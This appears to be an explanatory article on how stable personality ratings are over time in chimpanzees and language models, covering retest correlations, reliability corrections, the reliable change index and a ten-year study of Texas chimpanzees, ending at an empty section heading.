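# Stability of personality ratings over time in animals and language models

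## What does it mean for a personality rating to be stable?

A personality rating is a score for how strongly an individual shows some characteristic, such as sociability or curiosity. Psychologists usually score people by asking them to describe themselves. For animals, they ask keepers or field workers, a practice that Uher and Asendorpf (2008) trace back to 1938. Researchers have recently begun giving personality questionnaires to language models, the programs that generate chatbots' replies.

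*Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) defines traits as patterns of thought, feeling and behaviour that are relatively enduring and appear across a wide variety of situations. A rating that nobody can repeat a year later is therefore weak evidence of a trait. How weak depends on why the second score differs. The animal may really have changed, the first score may have been a poor measurement, somebody else may have filled in the second form, or the questionnaire may measure something different in an old animal than in a young one. "Stable" also has several meanings, and the same ratings can be stable in one sense and unstable in another.

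### How people rate an animal

In one example, *Personality in the chimpanzees of Gombe National Park* (Weiss, Wilson and colleagues, 2017), 18 Tanzanian field assistants filled in a questionnaire for each chimpanzee they knew well. Some of them had watched the animals for decades. The questionnaire listed 24 adjectives, each with a short explanation of what the word means for a chimpanzee. A "helpful" chimpanzee, for instance, is willing to assist or cooperate with others. The assistants rated each adjective from 1 (the trait is absent or negligible) to 7 (the animal shows extremely large amounts of it). They were told to judge by typical chimpanzee behaviour and not to discuss their ratings with one another.

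*Personality, subjective well-being, and the serotonin 1a receptor gene in common marmosets* uses a questionnaire from the same family, in which raters compare each animal with their own idea of what is average for the species. Two raters with different ideas of an average animal can therefore give different ratings to identical behaviour. A rater who compares old animals with other old animals may also record no change as they age, even if their behaviour changes.

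Averaging across raters deals with part of this problem. Between two and nine assistants rated each Gombe chimpanzee, and Weiss and colleagues took the mean so that one person's harshness or bad memory counted for less. They also dropped five adjectives, including "vulnerable" and "cool", because raters showed no useful agreement on them in at least one of the two chimpanzee communities.

The last step combines adjectives into traits. For dominance the formula was:

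dominance = (dominant − dependent + decisive + 8) / 3

The 8 reverses the rating for "dependent", since a very dependent animal should score low. A rating of 7 becomes 1, and a rating of 1 becomes 7. A chimpanzee rated 6 for dominant, 2 for dependent and 5 for decisive scores (6 − 2 + 5 + 8) / 3, or about 5.7, on the same scale of 1 to 7 as the original items.

Researchers group adjectives whose ratings rise and fall together across individuals, usually using a statistical method called factor analysis. In people, this has mostly produced five broad traits, the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety and unstable mood, whose opposite is emotional stability). King and Figueredo (1997), in *The Five-Factor Model plus Dominance in Chimpanzee Personality*, analysed ratings of 100 zoo chimpanzees on 43 adjectives and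 found six groups. Five resembled the human traits, and the sixth was dominance.

*Whither dominance?* (Altschul, 2024) describes dominance as a personality trait, a disposition to strive for high status. It separates this trait from social rank, the position an animal holds, which can change with age or the loss of an ally. "Rank-order stability" is a statistical term that applies to any trait and does not refer to social rank. In people, dominance usually counts as one part of extraversion.

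The six traits vary somewhat between studies. *Personality in Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* notes that some analyses have produced five groupings, with no separate dominance trait. In *Sex differences in longitudinal personality stability in chimpanzees*, Rawlings, Flynn and colleagues (2020) used a 40-item questionnaire in which two of the traits are called "methodical" and "reactivity/undependability". At Gombe, Weiss and colleagues used formulas from earlier studies of captive apes, but their own data fit those six traits less well. Two studies that both report on "openness" may therefore have calculated it from ratings on different adjectives.

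### Four kinds of stability

A study of stability measures the same individuals more than once, and each round of measurement is called a wave. Damian and colleagues compared how 1,795 Americans rated themselves in adolescence and 50 years later, and distinguished four questions that researchers can ask about such data.

Rank-order stability is how far individuals keep their positions relative to one another on a trait. For example, it is high for conscientiousness if the 16-year-olds who are more conscientious than their classmates are still more conscientious than them at 66. The usual measure is the retest correlation, which is the correlation between scores from two rounds of measurement. It is 1 when the two sets of scores fall on a rising straight line, and near 0 when the earlier scores don't help predict the later ones. Mean-level stability is how far the group's average score stays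 the same.

An invented example shows how the two can differ. Four chimpanzees have dominance scores at wave 1, and the last two columns give two possible sets of wave 2 scores.

| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 if every score rises by one | Wave 2 if Bo and Cleo swap places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Bo | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Cleo | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Dex | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Group mean | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Correlation with wave 1 | | 1.0 | 0.8 |

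If every score rises by one, the order stays the same and the retest correlation is 1.0, even though the group's mean dominance has risen by a full point on a seven-point scale. If Bo and Cleo swap scores, or Ada and Dex do, the order changes but the mean stays at 3.5, so a researcher who reported only means would call the group unchanged. The correlation falls only to 0.8 when Bo and Cleo swap, because they had adjacent scores, but it falls to −0.8 when Ada and Dex swap.

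Rank-order stability also requires a group. A single chimpanzee has no rank, so a study of one subject has to rely on the other two measures.

Individual-level stability concerns whether each subject's own score went up, went down or stayed the same, allowing for measurement error. When Bo and Cleo swap, half the animals change by one point, but the average stays the same. Whether one point is a real change depends on how noisy the ratings are. Researchers judge this with a reliable change index, which compares a subject's change with what error alone would typically produce. In their 50-year study, Damian and colleagues found reliable change in 20% to 60% of people, depending on the trait.

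Profile stability, or ipsative stability, is the degree to which the order of traits within one individual stays the same. Suppose Bo scores 6 for extraversion, 3.5 for agreeableness and 3 for dominance at wave 1. If Bo's dominance later rises to 4 and the other scores stay the same, dominance now ranks above agreeableness, so Bo's profile has changed. This can happen even when every animal gains one point on dominance and the group's order on that trait stays the same.

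An individual's profile can look stable partly because individuals of the same kind tend to have similar profiles. If most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, two strangers' profiles will match to some extent, and so will one person's profiles at two ages, even if nothing particular to that person has lasted. Damian and colleagues found an average profile stability of .37 over 50 years, but .17 for the distinctive part of the profile, which is how it differs from the typical pattern.

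The four measures also give different results in real data. Ibáñez, Viruela and colleagues (2016), in *An Investigation of Five Types of Personality Trait Continuity*, followed 234 Spanish adolescents from age 12 to 15. Average agreeableness and conscientiousness fell and the rank order was only moderately stable, but about 90% of the adolescents kept a consistent profile. In *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits*, the college students' average self-ratings showed no overall rise or fall over two and a half years, but the correlations between waves grew stronger, so the students' rank order had changed more at the start than it did later.

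### Why researchers ask for stability, and what it leaves open

Researchers cannot observe a trait directly, so they infer it from behaviour or from the impressions that behaviour leaves. An impression may equally come from a bad week, a recent fight or a guess, and repeating the measurement later is a way to rule out temporary causes. Stability also matters in practice because, as Rawlings and colleagues point out, experimenters often relate an ape's performance on a puzzle to personality ratings collected several years earlier. This makes sense only if the ratings still describe the animal.

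Gosling and Vazire (2002), in *Are we barking up the right tree?*, argued that researchers had to show that personality is a tenable concept for animals before they could learn anything from comparing animals with people. They took their criteria from the person–situation debate, psychologists' long dispute over whether behaviour depends on lasting traits or mostly on circumstances. Weiss (2017), in *A human model for primate personality*, reviews this sort of evidence for primates, covering whether raters agree, whether individuals keep their standing on a trait over time, whether the differences between them are partly heritable, and whether those differences predict anything else.

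Stability is separate from validity, which requires evidence that a score correlates with something independent, such as an observer's count of aggressive acts. Suppose a keeper decides in an ape's first month that it is bad-tempered and never reconsiders. The keeper's ratings will repeat almost perfectly for twenty years, but they will record the keeper's opinion. Averaging over several keepers does not help if they all share that opinion, for example because they assume that big males are dominant. Writing about the human evidence, Weiss argues that agreement, stability and heritability do not show that a difference between individuals is related to anything outside the setting where it was measured.

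A low retest correlation can also come from the measurement, even when the subject has changed little. Damian and colleagues discuss a study by Harris and colleagues in which teachers rated 14-year-olds, who then rated themselves 63 years later. The correlations ran from −.05 to .12, and Harris and colleagues concluded that personality hardly lasts over such a span. But the study used only one question for each characteristic, and the teachers had different knowledge of the participants than the participants had of themselves. Damian and colleagues think either fact could account for the result. Their own study used self-ratings at both waves and still found some stability after 50 years.

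Personality traits can change over time and still count as traits. Under what psychologists call the maturity principle, people tend to become more agreeable, more conscientious and emotionally steadier as they age. If everyone changes at about the same rate, the most careful people remain the most careful, and an early rating still identifies them. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) estimated average scores from age 15 to 90 using eight long-running surveys with 166,971 participants. Conscientiousness was 0.48 standard deviations higher at 90 than at 15 (a standard deviation is a common measure of how widely scores spread), neuroticism was 0.40 lower and extraversion 0.78 lower. "Less stable" in the title refers only to averages. The paper did not assess rank order, and changes of that size could occur whether people kept their places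 relative to one another or were thoroughly reshuffled. A reshuffle would be the greater threat to the idea of a trait, because an early rating would then be little help in predicting how people compare later.

The benchmark for people is the meta-analysis *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), which pooled longitudinal studies published since 2005, covering 178,503 people for rank order and 242,542 for averages. Rank-order stability rises through early life and levels off in young adulthood, with little sign of an increase after 25, while averages shift towards maturity and emotional stability keeps growing across the lifespan. Researchers have disputed whether rank-order stability declines again in old age, and Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues (2022) set out to resolve this in *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five*. Retest correlations also depend heavily on the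 interval between ratings. A textbook chapter, *Personality Stability*, cites a study that found correlations between .60 and .90 over ten years, while Damian and colleagues found an average of .23 over 50 years, or .31 after correcting for measurement error. A ten-year figure for chimpanzees should therefore be compared with a ten-year figure for people, preferably people at a similar stage of life.

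### How a language model produces an answer

A language model has no keeper who has known it for years. Researchers usually give the model the questionnaire and treat its answers as self-ratings, or they have people or other programs rate its writing. Either way, the score comes from text the model generated.

A language model contains a very large collection of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model, first on huge amounts of text and then on examples and feedback that steer it towards the behaviour they want. Answering a question does not change the weights. Given some text, the model uses them to calculate a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The software then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process until the answer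 is complete.

Suppose a model is given the questionnaire item "I enjoy meeting new people" and must answer with a number from 1 to 5. It might give the token "4" a probability of 60%, "3" a probability of 30% and "5" a probability of 10%. If the item is given in a hundred separate runs, the answer will be 4 about sixty times. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 changes them to roughly 78%, 20% and 2%, and as the temperature approaches 0, the probability of answering 4 approaches 100%. Many models write out some reasoning before they answer. Each token of that reasoning is drawn the same way, so two runs can diverge well before either produces a number.

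The probabilities depend on the weights and on the context, which is everything in the model's input before the question, including any earlier turns of the conversation. The context often begins with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the company running the service writes and the user may never see. A system prompt can tell the model to be brief or to play a persona, such as a cheerful shop assistant or a gloomy poet. The same weights can then produce very different answers to "I enjoy meeting new people". A new conversation starts without the old one in its context, unless the service has saved notes from it and adds them to the new context.

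Developers also replace their models. A model version is one released set of weights, and successive versions from one developer form a model family. Two versions in a family can have similar names but different weights, because the developer has trained the newer one further or built it from scratch.

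## How can real change be told from measurement noise?

Measuring the same thing twice rarely gives exactly the same result. Revelle and Condon (2014), in *Reliability*, describe a walk to work that takes 16 minutes one day, 15.5 the next and 16.5 on the third. Nobody would conclude from this that the walker is slowing down. Classical test theory, the standard account of measurement error in psychology, treats each result as a sum:

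observed score = true score + error

The true score is the average of endlessly repeated measurements under the same conditions. It may still be wrong, because it includes any bias that all the raters share, such as assuming that big males are dominant. Error is only the part of each measurement that varies at random and averages out to zero.

Random errors are uncorrelated with true scores, so the variance of the observed scores (the square of their standard deviation) is the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors. Reliability is the share of the observed variance that comes from true scores. Suppose a group's dominance scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 on a seven-point scale and a reliability of .64. Their variance is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which matches the reliability only by coincidence. Real differences between animals make up 64% of this variance, or 0.41, and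 error makes up the other 0.23. The standard deviation of the errors is the square root of 0.23, or 0.48 points.

Reliability therefore depends on the group as well as on the questionnaire. If the errors stay at 0.48 but the animals are more alike, so that the standard deviation of their scores is 0.7, reliability drops to .53. A researcher who studies only one language model has no differences between subjects, so reliability in this sense is undefined and the researcher can estimate only the size of the error.

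### What noise does to a retest correlation

Random errors at one wave are unrelated to random errors at the next, so whatever two sets of scores have in common must come from the true scores. The errors still add to the spread of the scores, and this pulls the correlation down:

observed correlation ≈ true stability × √(reliability at wave 1 × reliability at wave 2)

If the true stability is .80 and the reliability is .64 at both waves, the observed correlation will be about .51. If the reliability rises to .90 at the second wave, the observed correlation will be about .61. Even if no animal's true score changes relative to the others, a scale with a reliability of .64 at both waves will give a retest correlation of only .64.

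Differences in reliability make it risky to compare the stability of traits. Suppose that dominance and conscientiousness both have a true stability of .70, but keepers judge dominance with a reliability of .90 and conscientiousness with a reliability of only .40. The observed correlations over time will be .63 and .28. Conscientiousness will look far less stable only because keepers judge it less reliably.

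Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities corrects for measurement noise. Charles Spearman introduced this correction in 1904, and Revelle and Condon report that it raised the correlation between brothers' mental characteristics from .52 to .81. A correction that large depends heavily on the reliability estimate. Researchers can estimate reliability from agreement between raters, agreement between questionnaire items, or a second measurement soon after the first, and each method leaves out some source of error. *Nuanced HEXACO*, a meta-analysis of a six-trait model of human personality, divides its figures by short-term retest reliability to remove random error, and by agreement between different raters to remove effects of who did the rating. The second adjustment assumes, among other things, that different kinds of informant know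 the person equally well.

In a quick retest, people remember their earlier answers and repeat them, which makes the scale look more reliable than it is. Waiting longer weakens the memory but gives the subject time to change.

### Separating reliability from stability with three waves

Two waves of ratings give only one correlation, which is not enough to estimate both how stable the trait is and how reliably it was measured. A retest correlation of .50 could come from a perfectly stable trait measured badly, or from a trait that changed a great deal but was measured perfectly. In 1969 the sociologist David Heise showed that a third wave can separate these cases. Valera's *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability* explains the method and applies it to two small studies from the Philippines.

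It works because error and change leave different patterns. Error lowers the correlation between any two waves by the same factor, however far apart they are. Change accumulates, so it lowers the correlation between waves 1 and 3 more than the correlation between neighbouring waves. Write r12 for the observed correlation between waves 1 and 2, and s12 for the true stability between them. If reliability is the same at every wave, then:

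r12 = reliability × s12

r23 = reliability × s23

r13 = reliability × s12 × s23

Multiplying the first two lines and dividing by the third removes both stabilities:

reliability = r12 × r23 / r13

The true stabilities are calculated from the observed correlations as s12 = r13 / r23 and s23 = r13 / r12. Suppose the correlations are .56 between waves 1 and 2, .60 between waves 2 and 3, and .42 between waves 1 and 3. Reliability is then .56 × .60 / .42 = .80. True stability is .42 / .60 = .70 for the first interval, .42 / .56 = .75 for the second, and .70 × .75 = .53 for the whole period.

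In Valera's larger example, 74 adults took a test about natural family planning before a three-day training course, right after it, and six months later. Scores before and after the course correlated at .59, and Heise's formula gave a reliability of .98 and a stability of .60. On this analysis, the test was nearly free of error, and people's rankings changed because they learned different amounts. The .59 correlation alone would usually suggest a mediocre test.

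The method can also break down. When Valera applied it to 30 high school pupils' answers on attitude scales, one stability came out above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. Small samples make this likely, because the formula divides one uncertain number by another. According to *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability*, the estimates can vary widely from sample to sample, especially when stability is low. ("Simplex" is the technical name for this kind of model.)

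Equal reliability is also a strong assumption. Valera describes a variant by Wiley and Wiley that instead assumes equal error at each wave and calculates a separate reliability for each. Neither assumption is safe in animal research. For example, Rawlings and colleagues had 17 raters at their first wave and eight at their second, and averaging eight people's ratings normally leaves more error than averaging 17.

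### Lasting traits and passing states

Heise's method also assumes that an individual's standing at wave 3 depends only on its standing at wave 2, with no pull back towards an earlier level. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* reports that even minor departures from this pattern can badly distort the result. Personality could easily depart from it, since an ape that has been irritable for a year after losing a companion may later return to its usual self.

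Psychologists deal with this by splitting the true score in two. A trait is the part that lasts, and a state is a real condition that passes, such as a bad mood or an illness. A score then has three components:

observed score = lasting trait + passing state + error

Suppose that the trait accounts for 50% of the variance, the state for 30% and error for 20%, and that states at neighbouring waves correlate at .50. The retest correlation will then be .65 between neighbouring waves and about .58 between waves 1 and 3. From these correlations, Heise's formula gives a reliability of .73, although trait and state together account for 80% of the variance. His model is further off on the correlation between waves 1 and 10, which would be .24 if change continued as the model assumes, but would actually be about .50 because the trait lasts.

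Researchers need more than one measurement within each wave to tell a state from error. Two ratings from the same week share the trait and the state but not the error, while two ratings from years apart share only the trait. If the first pair correlates at .80 and the second at .50, then 50% of the variance is trait, 30% is state and 20% is error. Revelle and Condon mention a formal version of this method, the state-trait-occasion model. Animal researchers seldom have such data, and try to keep states out of the ratings through the instructions they give raters. Rawlings and colleagues, for instance, told raters to disregard particular or recent incidents.

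Whether a state counts as noise depends on the question, just as daily weather is noise to someone who studies climate. Even measures of passing states usually reflect some lasting trait. Revelle and Condon cite a study in which high school students' positive emotions correlated at .34 with the same measure three years later. Intelligence is much more stable, with scores at age 11 correlating at .66 with scores on the same test 68 years later.

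### Single and averaged intraclass correlations

Many studies of ratings report an intraclass correlation (ICC) instead of an ordinary correlation. The ICC has at least six versions, which can give very different values for the same data. In Revelle and Condon's example, four judges score the same six subjects, and the ICC ranges from .17 to .91 depending on the version.

Part of that range comes from how each version treats differences in leniency between judges. The harshest judge in the example gives an average score of 2.5, and the most generous gives 7.7. Absolute-agreement versions count this gap as error, while consistency versions ignore it and measure only how similarly the judges order and space the subjects. The same choice comes up when comparing two waves of ratings instead of judges. In the previous section's invented example, all four chimpanzees gained one point in dominance.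 Their consistency ICC across the waves is 1.0, but their absolute-agreement ICC is .77 because it counts the rise in the average as error.

The rest of the range comes from whether the ICC describes one score or an average of several. Averaging cancels some of the error, so the averaged figure is higher. A formula known as Spearman–Brown connects the two, where k is the number of scores in the average:

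averaged ICC = k × single ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × single ICC)

In the example with four judges, a single consistency ICC of .71 becomes an averaged one of .91. With two waves k is 2, and rearranging the formula gives:

single ICC = averaged ICC / (2 − averaged ICC)

An averaged ICC of .80 is therefore a single ICC of .67, and one of .50 is a single ICC of only .33.

If a study gives each animal the mean of eight raters' scores, the averaged ICC across raters is the right measure of that mean's reliability and belongs in the correction formula. For stability, the single ICC across waves is the right measure because it shows how well an old rating matches a new one. It is also the one to compare with an ordinary retest correlation. An averaged ICC across two waves describes the reliability of an animal's mean score over both waves. Which ICC is reported can change how a result is classified. Rawlings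 and colleagues, who reported averaged ICCs across waves, used a scheme that calls values from .75 to .90 good and values from .50 to .75 moderate. Under that scheme, an averaged ICC of .80 across two waves is good, but the equivalent single ICC of .67 is only moderate.

### Has this individual changed?

Correlations describe groups, but Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, wanted to know whether an individual psychotherapy client had changed. They complained that comparing group averages gave very little information about this, and proposed the reliable change index, which takes three steps to calculate.

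The first step is to find how far a single score typically lies from the true score. This is the standard error of measurement:

SEM = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

A change score is the difference between two measurements, each with its own error. The variances of independent errors add up, so the typical error in a difference is larger by a factor of √2:

Sdiff = √2 × SEM

The index is the observed change divided by Sdiff. If the true score has not changed and the errors follow a bell curve, the index will fall between −1.96 and 1.96 in 95% of cases. Jacobson and Truax treat an index outside that range as reliable change. In their example, a client's score rises from 32.5 to 47.5 on a measure with a standard deviation of 7.5 and a reliability of .80. Sdiff is 4.74, and the index is 15 / 4.74 = 3.16, so the client has very probably changed.

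On a seven-point personality scale with a standard deviation of 0.8, the result depends heavily on reliability:

| Reliability | SEM | Sdiff | Smallest change that counts | Chance of detecting a true change of one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .64 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 1.33 | 31% |
| .90 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 80% |

A more reliable scale will detect more "changers" even when the animals have changed by the same amount, so percentages of changers are comparable between traits or studies only if the reliabilities are similar. This matters when interpreting the results of Rawlings and colleagues, who classed between 2% and 58% of chimpanzees as changed, depending on the trait.

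An animal that shows no reliable change may still have changed. McAleavey (2021), in *When (Not) to Rely on the Reliable Change Index*, argues that the index is highly insensitive to real changes. According to a calculation in a 2023 supplement to that article, a true change as large as Sdiff passes the threshold only 17% of the time. When it does pass, the observed change is on average about two and a half times the true one, because a change of that size can pass only when measurement error in the same direction adds to it. Blampied (2022), in *Reliable change and the reliable change index*, defends the method as simple and still useful, but prefers the label "indeterminate" for people who fall short of the threshold. Researchers who study animals would do well to use the same label.

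The opposite mistake is to treat a few apparent changes as real. Turcsán, Wallis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Individual and group level personality change across the lifespan in dogs* that chance alone should make 2.5% of subjects appear to rise and 2.5% appear to fall. A study of 50 animals and six traits makes 300 comparisons, so about 15 will pass the threshold even if nothing has changed.

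The threshold for real change depends on the reliability estimate. Blampied notes that the standard error of measurement is not a fixed property of a questionnaire, and that psychologists still disagree about which reliability coefficient to use. For a long study, the retest correlation over the whole period is clearly the wrong choice. Suppose the reliability is really .90 but the scores correlate at only .50 over ten years because the animals have changed. Putting .50 into the formula treats all that change as error and raises the threshold from 0.70 to 1.57 points. Agreement between raters within one wave can make the threshold too low, because it can miss errors that all the raters share that month.

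For language models, researchers can measure the error directly by running the same unchanged model twice, which is called a null test. They have to repeat the test for each release because, according to Lin's (2027) review, *From Prompts to Constructs*, evidence of reliability does not carry over to new versions.

The best remedy for noise is to take more measurements. The supplement to McAleavey's article gives the example of a child who measures 98 cm and, a month later, 99 cm. If readings are typically half a centimetre out, that difference proves little. Five readings on each occasion, averaging 97.4 and 99.6 cm, would leave little doubt that the child had grown. Repeated ratings are much easier to get from a language model than from keepers, but Lin warns against treating 1,000 answers from one model as 1,000 independent participants. The extra answers show more precisely how that model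 responds to the prompt, but not how models differ.

Noise is an even bigger problem when researchers rank individuals by how much they changed, for example to see whether animals that moved to a new enclosure changed most. Revelle and Condon give a formula for the reliability of a difference between two scores. If both scores have a reliability of .64 and correlate at .50, the reliability of their difference is only .28. If both have a reliability of .90 and the correlation is the same, it is .80.

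### What the index misses

The threshold of 1.96 protects against random error in a subject picked without regard to its score, but gives much less protection for extreme subjects. An animal with an unusually high score probably has a fairly high true score and some luck, and the luck is unlikely to repeat. Its next score will tend to be closer to the average, an effect known as regression to the mean. Revelle and Condon recall flight instructors who noticed that trainees did worse after praise and better after punishment, and concluded that praise was harmful. The trainees would have followed the same pattern if the instructors had said nothing.

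The size of the effect is predictable. An individual's expected true score is the group's mean plus the individual's distance from the mean multiplied by the reliability. In a group with a mean dominance of 4, a standard deviation of 0.8 and a reliability of .64, an ape that scores 5.6 has an expected score of 4 + 0.64 × 1.6, or about 5.0, at the next wave. Its score should fall by about 0.6 points even if the ape hasn't changed. The chance of a false "reliable decrease" is then about 11%, more than four times the nominal 2.5%.

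This complicates any comparison of subjects grouped by their first scores. Turcsán and colleagues, for example, divided 37 dogs into low, intermediate and high scorers on the first test and compared how much each group changed over about four years. Noise alone would make the low group's scores rise and the high group's fall. Researchers can avoid this problem by sorting the animals using half of the first-wave raters and calculating change from the other half, whose errors did not affect the sorting.

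Changing raters causes a different kind of false alarm. Suppose a new panel rates every animal half a point higher than the old one did, although no animal has changed. With a reliability of .64, about 11% of the animals will show a reliable increase. With a reliability of .90, about 29% will, because the threshold for a reliable change is lower. Better agreement within each panel therefore makes this error more common. The retest correlation does not reveal the error, because every score shifts equally.

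Keeping the same raters avoids this, but they may hold on to old opinions and so hide real change. The most useful design has some old raters and some new ones. In Rawlings and colleagues' study, four people rated the chimpanzees in both waves, so their ratings can be checked for the change that appears in the full averages. New raters could also score video of the animals from the first wave, which would show how lenient they are compared with the original raters.

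The questionnaire itself may also come to measure something different. Measurement invariance is the condition that it measures the same thing in the same way at both waves. Psychologists usually test for it with a model of each item:

item rating = starting level + weight × trait + error

The weight is how strongly the item reflects the trait. "Playful" may be a good sign of extraversion in a young chimpanzee, whose social life involves a lot of play, and a poor one in a 40-year-old. If so, the item's weight falls as the animals age, and a total that includes it no longer ranks them on quite the same quality. The starting level can shift too. If raters expect less play from older animals and mark every adult down by one point on "playful", the average of four extraversion items will fall by a quarter of a point even if the animals are as extraverted as before. Researchers can compare averages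 across waves only if both the weights and the starting levels have stayed the same. Comparing rank order mainly requires stable weights.

Testing measurement invariance properly usually takes hundreds of subjects. Longitudinal studies of apes have a few dozen, so most of them have to assume it. Revelle and Condon quote the psychologist Truman Kelley, who wrote in 1942 that a reliability coefficient has "embodied in it a belief or point of view of the investigator". Part of that belief is that the test measures the same thing when somebody takes it again. Kelley's counterexample was a geometry proof, which tests reasoning the first time and partly tests memory the second.

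The assumption is even shakier for language models, because the questionnaires were written for people. Lin cites work in which models agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts, and notes that models' answers may not group into the same five traits as human answers. A questionnaire could also work differently in two versions of the same model. If a new version agrees with more statements regardless of their content, its scores will rise on every trait that has more positively than negatively worded items, and the index will show reliable change.

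### Conditions for a claim of genuine change

A claim that an individual's trait has really changed is convincing to the extent that it meets these conditions:

- The change is larger than the measurement error, and the researchers have estimated that error over an interval too short for the trait to change.
- If the claim is that many individuals changed, there are clearly more of them than the 5% expected by chance.
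- The change is larger than regression to the mean would produce from the same starting score.
- Raters who took part in both waves also report it, or the researchers have measured how much more lenient the new raters are.
- The items still go together as they did before, and the change does not come from one or two of them.
- It is still there at a later measurement, so a passing state is an unlikely explanation.
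- Something other than the questionnaire has changed in the same direction, such as an observer's counts of the relevant behaviour.

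## How stable are chimpanzee ratings over years and decades?

Between 2006 and 2008, staff at the National Center for Chimpanzee Care in Bastrop, Texas, rated the personalities of the chimpanzees they looked after. Rawlings and colleagues had staff rate 50 of the same chimpanzees again on the same 40 items in 2015 and 2016. Few ape studies have repeated a questionnaire after so long. The 25 males and 25 females were 5 to 39 years old at the start, with an average age of 18.

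The second wave used the same questionnaire as the first, but only four of its eight raters had been among the 17 in the first wave. All the raters had worked with the chimpanzees daily for at least six months, and some for about twenty years.

### Ten years in Texas

The table gives the main results. The averaged ICCs are the published measure of rank-order stability, and the single ICCs are calculated from them using the formula in the previous section.

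| Trait (number of items) | Mean, wave 1 to wave 2 | Averaged ICC | Single ICC | Reliably up | Reliably down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance (8) | 4.19 to 4.64 | .854 | .75 | 18% | 0% |
| Extraversion (6) | 4.78 to 4.69 | .712 | .55 | 2% | 0% |
| Reactivity/undependability (16) | 3.90 to 3.33 | .661 | .49 | 2% | 56% |
| Openness (6) | 4.73 to 4.75 | .596 | .42 | 10% | 8% |
| Agreeableness (2) | 4.32 to 4.11 | .535 | .37 | 2% | 10% |
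| Methodical (2) | 4.65 to 4.62 | .493 | .33 | 4% | 2% |

(The published table gives 4.51 as the second mean for methodical, but its own figures for males and females average 4.62.)

Average ratings of dominance, reactivity and agreeableness changed by more than chance would explain. Dominance rose by 0.53 points in males and 0.38 in females, while reactivity fell in both sexes. Agreeableness fell by 0.21 overall, but this average combines a fall of 0.48 in males with almost no change in females. Openness fell slightly in males and rose slightly in females, so the two changes cancelled out in the average.

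Only one of the 50 animals changed reliably on extraversion, and three did on methodical. Measurement error alone should produce two or three such changes per trait, so there is no sign of individual change on either. On openness, the group's average hardly moved, yet nine animals changed reliably, five upwards and four downwards. On reactivity, 29 animals changed reliably, 28 of them downwards.

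### How well did the animals keep their places?

Rawlings and colleagues describe stability as good for dominance, poor for the methodical trait, and in between for the other four traits. These labels refer to the averaged ICCs. The single ICCs are lower, at .75 for dominance and .37 for agreeableness.

With a correlation of .75 and scores that follow a bell curve, if two of the chimpanzees are picked at random, the one with the higher dominance score in the first wave will still have the higher score ten years later about 77% of the time. For agreeableness the figure is 62%, compared with 50% by chance. Two experiments on apes from this colony, one with puzzle boxes and one with unequal rewards, relied on old ratings. Old dominance scores seem usable for such work, but old agreeableness scores provide rather little information.

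Some of the stability in dominance could come from a shared assumption that males are dominant. But a rough estimate from the published means and spreads for each sex suggests that the single ICC for dominance is still about .68 within each sex, so most of the stability comes from differences among males and among females.

The next question is how much the noise in the ratings lowered these figures. Rawlings and colleagues report averaged reliabilities for dominance of .64 in the first wave and .84 in the second. For agreeableness they were .51 and .72. The correction from the previous section then gives:

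dominance: .75 / √(.64 × .84) = 1.02

agreeableness: .37 / √(.51 × .72) = .60

A true stability above 1 is impossible, so the correction must be too large. The most likely cause is the first-wave reliability. A single rater's dominance scores had a reliability of .48, so averaging 17 such raters should give .94. The reported .64 is about what two raters would give, although the paper states that all raters rated all the chimpanzees. If the full panels of 17 and eight did rate every animal, the corrected stabilities are about .83 for dominance and .40 for agreeableness.

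The four returning raters would also make the correction overshoot. The correction relies on agreement between different raters, so it treats one rater's personal opinion of an animal as error. But someone who rates in both waves brings the same opinion to each, which raises the correlation between waves instead of lowering it as error would.

Either way, dominance remains far more stable than agreeableness (.83 to 1 against .40 to .60). Poor measurement does not explain the gap, although its size is somewhat uncertain with only 50 animals. The 95% range for the single ICC is about .59 to .85 for dominance and .10 to .58 for agreeableness.

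We can't tell from these data whether the methodical trait is stable. Its single ICC of .33 is the lowest of the six, but raters also agreed least about this trait. The correction raises the ICC to .85 with the published reliabilities but only to .41 with full panels. The scale has only two items, "methodical" and "self-caring", and in the study that introduced the trait, it did not correlate with traits from other chimpanzee questionnaires.

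### Did it matter who did the rating?

Rawlings and colleagues also split the animals into 14 whose raters were the same in both waves and 36 whose raters differed. These are the averaged ICCs:

| Trait | Same raters (14 animals) | Different raters (36 animals) |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | .529 | .551 |
| Extraversion | .479 | .589 |
| Reactivity/undependability | .631 | .559 |
| Openness | .493 | .824 |
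| Agreeableness | .551 | .309 |
| Methodical | .515 | .025 |

If raters keep their old opinions, the first column should be higher for all six traits. It is higher for three and lower for three. (The paper's text gives the count as four of six, which its table does not support.) With 14 animals, the converted ICC of .36 for dominance has a 95% range from about −.2 to .75, so differences of the size in the table could easily be due to chance.

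The dominance row is also odd, because the ICC is .854 for all 50 animals but only about .54 in each subgroup. That can happen when the subgroups have very different averages, since the gap between them raises the overall correlation. Here the 14 animals and the 36 would have to differ in dominance by about 2.7 standard deviations, which is hard to believe. Perhaps the subgroup figures came from fewer raters and so contain more noise. And if every rater rated every animal, as the paper states, it is unclear how the animals could be divided by rater. I would put very little weight on this comparison, and it doesn't show that changing raters made no difference.

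### Calmer chimpanzees or kinder raters?

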